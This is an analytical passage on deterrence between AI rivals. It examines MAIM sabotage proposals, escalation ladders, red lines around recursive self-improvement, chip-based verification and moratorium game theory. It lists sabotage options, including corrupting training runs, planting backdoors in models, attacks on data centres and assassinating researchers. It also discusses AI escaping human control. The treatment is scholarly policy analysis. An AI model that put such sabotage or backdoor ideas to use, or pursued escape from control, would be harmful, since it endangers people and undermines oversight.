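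The short American lead favours Goldwasser's view. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that any lab with a strong enough model can find them, although the companies have not said whether they found the same ones. If they made the discoveries in the summer and Chinese models are about seven months behind, a Chinese lab could have a strong enough model early in 2027. It might take longer, because the American models were unreleased. Either date falls well before the federal deadline of 2030. The companies' silence about timing makes sense, because a rival that knew when an American model first succeeded could estimate when its own would.

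A pause could still be useful if the next step was to turn a theoretical attack into a practical one, because the labs would avoid making something a spy could steal ready to use. But it would gain months at most, and the repairs will take years. Faster repair would help against both theft and rediscovery.

The table compares AI models and AI-made discoveries with nuclear and cyber weapons on the three properties.

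| | Is it secret? | Does it lose its effect with time? | Does showing it destroy its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Partly: satellites can count silos, but submarines hide | Slowly: warheads need upkeep, and defences take years to build | No: a rival that knows about a missile still cannot reliably stop it |
| Cyber weapons | Mostly: outsiders cannot see tools or footholds | Yes, unpredictably: targets patch and change their systems | Often: the rival can fix the flaw or remove the intruder |
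| AI models | Partly: rivals can test released models but not hidden ones | The ability lasts, but rivals match it within months | No: the model still works, though wide access lets rivals copy it |
| AI-made discoveries | Mostly: labs can hide them, but warnings give clues | Yes, at the speed of repair: weeks for a browser, years for encryption | Yes, but slowly if repair is slow, and rivals may learn the attack |

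## Can AI rivals deter each other without knowing the balance?

The best-known plan for deterrence between AI rivals does not require either of them to know who is ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the sabotage regime that Arnold criticised. The three argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm every rival, so rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to producing it. A government that expected this would have little reason to bid for dominance.

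MAIM still requires each government to observe enough to judge whether a rival is about to pull decisively ahead and whether it could stop that rival in time.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. In a RAND paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM works only if each side can disarm the other by striking first, whereas peace in the Cold War rested on neither being able to.

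### A ladder of sabotage

The threatened measures run from mild to extreme:

1. Spying on the rival's AI companies
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres
4. Missile strikes or other physical attacks on data centres and their power supply
5. Attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) suggests some steps for an escalation ladder. China might pay American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, or assassinate leading researchers. At the extreme, it could detonate a nuclear weapon high above the United States so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecked electronics across the country. Escalating in steps gives the rival a chance to back down at each one, and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures work before trying harsher ones.

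The proposal also includes measures to limit escalation. States would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and discuss which kinds of AI development they would not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and open them to inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like preparation for a sprint.

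Delaney distinguishes the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Critics often conflate the two, but the prediction could be right even if the recommendation is terrible.

### Threats that a state cannot show

The lower steps of the ladder are cyber operations, which have the same weaknesses as other cyber weapons. A foothold in a data centre can lapse, and showing it to the rival invites its removal. The case for MAIM in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* requires the United States to make clear how it would treat a rival's destabilising project. A government can announce that it would sabotage the project, but it cannot safely prove that it has access to a particular cluster of chips. It can more easily prove that it has missiles, but it would be more afraid to use them.

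Sabotage may also take too long to prepare. Stuxnet took five years to develop, but a government that waited for signs of a sprint towards superintelligence might have only months to act. It would need to have broken in beforehand, perhaps into data centres that did not exist two years earlier.

Even a working attack may achieve little. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy. If a lab saves a copy every day and notices the damage after ten days, it loses ten days of work. Code that destroys hardware would have to reach many kinds of chips under different operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed. Even Stuxnet missed most of the centrifuges it might have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes,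 the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides slowed down, but he had not yet seen sabotage stop AI development in any game.

Delay might be enough, though Abecassis treats it as a failure. If the United States led by seven months, its average lead from 2023 to 2025, and sabotage set it back six, China would be only a month behind and have much less to fear. This works only if China can keep its own projects running, since the United States could delay them in return.

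A state could also threaten one form of sabotage without offering proof. Delaney suggests that China might insert a hidden backdoor into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. Engineers can search a network for an intruder, but showing that a model with trillions of weights contains no backdoor is much harder. Even if the claim were a bluff, American generals might hesitate to let the model run their air defences.

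Secret footholds could also make both sides too confident. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised it. Gartzke and Lindsay described this danger for nuclear command systems. In an AI race, each government might believe, perhaps wrongly, that it could disable the other's project at the last moment, and so see no need to slow down or negotiate.

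### When a small chance is enough

Governments have tolerated great uncertainty about cyber power because misjudging it has rarely harmed them much. The same uncertainty could be far more dangerous if they believed that losing an AI race would be a catastrophe.

Let p be the chance that a rival is near a decisive lead, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of acting to stop it. Acting looks worthwhile if

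p × L > C

Suppose a government can prevent a possible loss by accepting a certain loss of 10 units. It should act only if the probability of the possible loss is above 0.5 when that loss would be 20 units, or above 0.01 when it would be 1,000.

| Loss if the rival gets a decisive lead (L) | Cost of acting (C) | Acting looks worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
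| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The analyst in the earlier example put the chance of a Chinese sprint for superintelligence at 5 per cent before seeing any sign of one, and at 56 per cent after seeing two. The analyst would recommend action only after seeing both signs if the loss were 20, but the original 5 per cent would be enough if the loss were 1,000.

Reassuring such a government is hard. Suppose inspectors visit China's data centres, never raise a false alarm, and would catch four sprints in five. If they find nothing, the analyst's estimate falls from 5 per cent to about 1.04 per cent, still just over the threshold. Inspectors who would catch nine in ten would lower it to about 0.5 per cent.

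The formula leaves out the chance that sabotage fails. If an attack had a one-in-ten chance of stopping the rival, its expected benefit would be a tenth as large, and the threshold in the third row would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The cost also depends on the method. Hacking a data centre might cost 10, but a missile strike on a nuclear power could easily cost 500, which puts the threshold back at 50 per cent. By this calculation, we should expect a great deal of cyber sabotage and few missile strikes, much as in the tabletop exercises.

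Some countries would also lose more than others by falling behind in AI. Delaney notes that there is no fixed threshold for winning, and that China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. Russia cannot expect to stay that close. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. Better security at American labs might therefore frighten rivals by removing their chance to catch up through theft.

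### Would a government believe the stakes are that high?

AI rivals probably can't yet deter each other without knowing the balance. According to Rendall and colleagues, officials have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts, on most accounts, see the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there.

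Scholars also disagree about whether a decisive lead is possible. Some worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a nearly perfect missile defence. James Fearon, a bargaining theorist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them, according to Rendall and colleagues. If he is right, the true loss is much smaller than 1,000. But a government acts on its own estimate of the loss, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that national security officials may come to fear a decisive advantage even while its technical possibility remains deeply uncertain. They would fear, in part, that the winner would threaten their country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling".

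Delaney puts rough numbers on the MAIM prediction, taking China as the state that fears falling behind. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he gives another 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give

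0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

These are personal judgements, and small changes to them change the result considerably. It would be 15 per cent if all three were ten points lower and 39 per cent if all three were ten points higher.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They judged the chance of preventive war to be low, but higher if a state were trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it were trying to prevent one. This may be because a state with a monopoly would have better weapons, and so would lose less by attacking. It would also have good reason to expect its rival to catch up soon.

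A crisis is still possible. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

### Red lines

A red line is a threshold that a rival must not cross. Abecassis checks MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence:

1. A rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
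2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can explain the line clearly.
4. It is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. It is believably willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

He considers the first three the main problem. The proposers' leading example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Abecassis argues that responding at that point would be very late, and that developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may have begun, because AI engineering already depends so much on coding agents.

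Small increases in the share of work done by AI can make research much faster. In a simplified model where AI does a share f of research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50 per cent, ten times at 90 per cent and twenty times at 95 per cent. A foreign spy could easily miss the move from 90 to 95 per cent, although it doubles the pace. People would still be involved at 95 per cent, so nobody would have crossed the line.

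Drawing the line earlier creates other difficulties. A company that trains a model to be better at programming has probably also made it better at AI research, whether or not it meant to. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training when engineers give it better tools. Foreign governments would have to judge all this from a distance, and Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, also thinks they cannot do so well enough.

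Abecassis also finds a circular argument here. The proposers say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections the state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something other than dangerous AI projects, such as unrelated industries, and he knows of no precedent for that.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. They also point out that laws often rely on vague terms such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Delaney gives the example of a NATO country that has not said exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft. Russia would probably send more aircraft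 if it were sure that nobody would fire.

The power grid is a weaker precedent than some suggest. A decade without a major attack doesn't show whether rivals feared retaliation or had no reason to attack. Everyone would also notice a sudden national blackout, while recursive AI self-improvement would develop gradually inside a company. That makes it more like Volt Typhoon's footholds in American infrastructure, which China kept for years despite American threats. Rivals can also believe the threat of retaliation for a grid attack, because they know the United States has nuclear weapons.

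They also argue that if other communication fails, early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who was responsible. A company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers. Unattributed sabotage can slow a project, but to warn a rival, the attacker has to let it know who did it and why.

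### Can the threat be carried out, and would it deter?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all then writing for RAND, doubted the threat was believable. As Mazarr summarises their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other's laboratories with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also thought a state that won the race quickly enough could prevent the attack.

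Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an attacker has other targets. They say the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Protecting everything at once would take time and money away from AI development. This is a good reply about capability, but a blockade of chip supplies could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

The RAND critics raised another objection that is harder to answer. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is successfully sabotaged. If it believes that sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of success, continuing still leaves a 30 per cent chance of winning. The threat therefore deters only if an attack would make the state lose more than the project itself. Abecassis similarly expects sabotage alone to be too weak a deterrent, and he fears that states would turn to broader punishment, which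 is more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals have options besides racing and stopping. Sabotage would target especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so a rival could avoid it by developing AI more slowly and safely. This is probably their best argument, because the rival would gain something by complying. But the argument still depends on outsiders being able to tell the slow method from the fast one. They also argue that a rival that hardened its projects and refused all talks would reveal its intentions, but a government that was merely afraid of sabotage might do the same.

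In an early critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) also doubted that one state could get decisively ahead when the United States and China were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. This disagreement is about AI itself, so no theory of deterrence can settle it.

### Resilience instead of threats

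Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the damage from losing the race. In Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather good intelligence on the other, keep up in AI development, and prepare its society for accidents and attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with its dangers building up gradually.

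In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. Their plan likewise aims neither to win the race nor to restrict it. In the formula, both plans reduce L, so a government can tolerate more doubt about its rival.

Resilience can make the balance harder to observe. Mazarr wants to hide and disperse parts of the American AI industry, while MAIM's supporters want data centres to stay visible and exposed. If both countries hid their computing power, each would lose sight of the part of its rival's programme that is easiest to count. Mazarr also emphasises better intelligence, which might make up for this, but the two aims conflict. His plan also depends on gradual progress. If recursive self-improvement did produce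 a sudden lead, promises and backup systems might not reassure anyone.

### Substitutes for a measured balance

Governments could also agree on rules that do not depend on knowing who is ahead. Some of these have been tried between cyber rivals.

| Substitute | Closest cyber precedent | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on conduct | The 2015 UN norms and the US–China promise on commercial theft | States accepted them in principle, but hacking continued |
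| Notification and hotlines | The US–Russia hotline of 2013 | The United States reportedly used it in 2016, with unclear results |
| Guarantees built into chips | None | Untested |
| Verified limits on training | None: no cyber agreement limits what a state may own | Untested |

Limits on conduct suit harmful uses of AI because an attack has a victim who can complain. They could cover AI-run attacks on hospitals, and Mazarr's promise not to attack AI projects is another such limit. But cyber norms do not clearly forbid gaining a foothold in a network without doing damage, and a rule on how states use AI would likewise not cover a secret training run. The tacit limits that some theorists see in cyberspace have a similar gap, since rivals learn them by watching each other's actions.

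Delaney points out that if the United States pledged never to use superintelligence to overthrow China's government, nobody could enforce the pledge once it was dominant. He suggests building the limit into the AI itself, so that a model would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that American leaders would accept such a strict constraint.

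Notification would help most with false alarms. China could explain that a stockpile of chips was for a cloud service, or the United States could deny having caused a fire at a Chinese data centre. But a government preparing a sprint would offer the same explanation, so the other side would have little reason to believe it without a way to check. The 2013 hotline had the same limit. It could carry a warning quickly but could not show whether Russia had changed its plans.

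### Guarantees built into chips

Computer chips might make such statements checkable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes "flexHEGs", small security processors that would sit beside AI chips inside tamper-resistant cases. They could confirm facts about what a chip had computed, such as the size of a training run, or block forbidden work. In principle, a state could prove that it was obeying a limit without handing over its models or data.

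The first difficulty is getting both countries to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, so Chinese officials would have reason to fear a hidden flaw in an American design. The two countries could design the device together and justify every choice. Or each could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent.

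Inspectors would also have to catch tampering in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. The chance of finding at least one of n compromised devices is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Random testing would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a chance of over 99 per cent if there were 5,000. It should therefore catch a state that tampers with enough chips for a huge secret training run. The chance of catching a single compromised device is only 0.1 per cent, and one altered chip might be enough to steal a powerful model. The proposal adds other safeguards, including oversight of factories and a register of chips. States would also have to deal with the powerful chips that already exist without these devices.

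Aarne and Petrie say such devices could support two kinds of promise. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee would let a state get ahead but forbid it from building certain things, such as missile defences that could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. Leading states would prefer a sovereignty guarantee, but lagging states have good reason to insist on a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have influence, because an unforeseen weapon might appear only after the leader had become far stronger.

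One balance-of-power guarantee resembles a milder version of MAIM. Each group of states could switch off much of the other's AI computing power through a licence that the chips need to run. They would rarely use this ability, but it would give the weaker side leverage to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology.

Such a veto avoids several weaknesses of cyber sabotage, because each side could show it to the other without losing it, and it would still work after a company updated its software. But it would give a rival power over an economy that depended on AI, and anyone who hacked the licensing system could shut down the chips. Many governments would probably refuse it for those reasons.

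Agreements could also differ in how firmly they bind their members. If the devices only confirmed compliance, a state could stop taking part at any moment, and the others would have to respond. If the devices enforced the rules, changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most members. A state could still leave by making new chips without the devices, but this would take time and warn its rivals.

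### Verified limits on training

Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed to train the best models. Factories and large data centres are easier to watch than research, and a rival could act long before a crisis. An earlier line would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

AI would keep improving under a cap on computing power because, as Aarne and Petrie note, better algorithms would produce better models from the same inputs. If better algorithms doubled the value of each computation every year, a developer under a fixed cap would have the equivalent of eight times as much computing power after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and to do that well they would need to know how fast a rival's algorithms were improving. A cap on what models can do would be more direct,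 but it would require tests that a cheating developer could not fool.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a joint moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, and argues that this becomes more likely the worse states think losing control of AI would be. Opponents of a moratorium say that each state would still want to cheat. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, cites the Chinese company Alibaba's plans to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

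An invented example shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose two states have agreed not to race. Winning a race is worth 100 to a state and losing is worth −100, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is also a chance x that AI escapes human control, which is worth −1,000 to each state. A state that races while its rival keeps the agreement can expect 100 − 1,000x. If x is 5 per cent, it expects to gain 50, so it cheats. If x is 20 per cent, it expects to lose 100, so a state that trusts its rival keeps the agreement. But a state that knows its rival is racing does better to race too, because it then expects to lose 200 instead of 300.

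Each state's decision then depends on how likely it thinks the other is to cheat:

| Believed chance of losing control if anyone races | A state keeps to the moratorium if it thinks the rival's chance of cheating is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never keeps to it |
| 12% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 75% |

A government that mainly fears a rival's victory may act on a 1 per cent suspicion, and no inspection is likely to satisfy it for long. One more worried about losing control of AI can accept more doubt about its rival, because a rival that cheated would endanger itself too.
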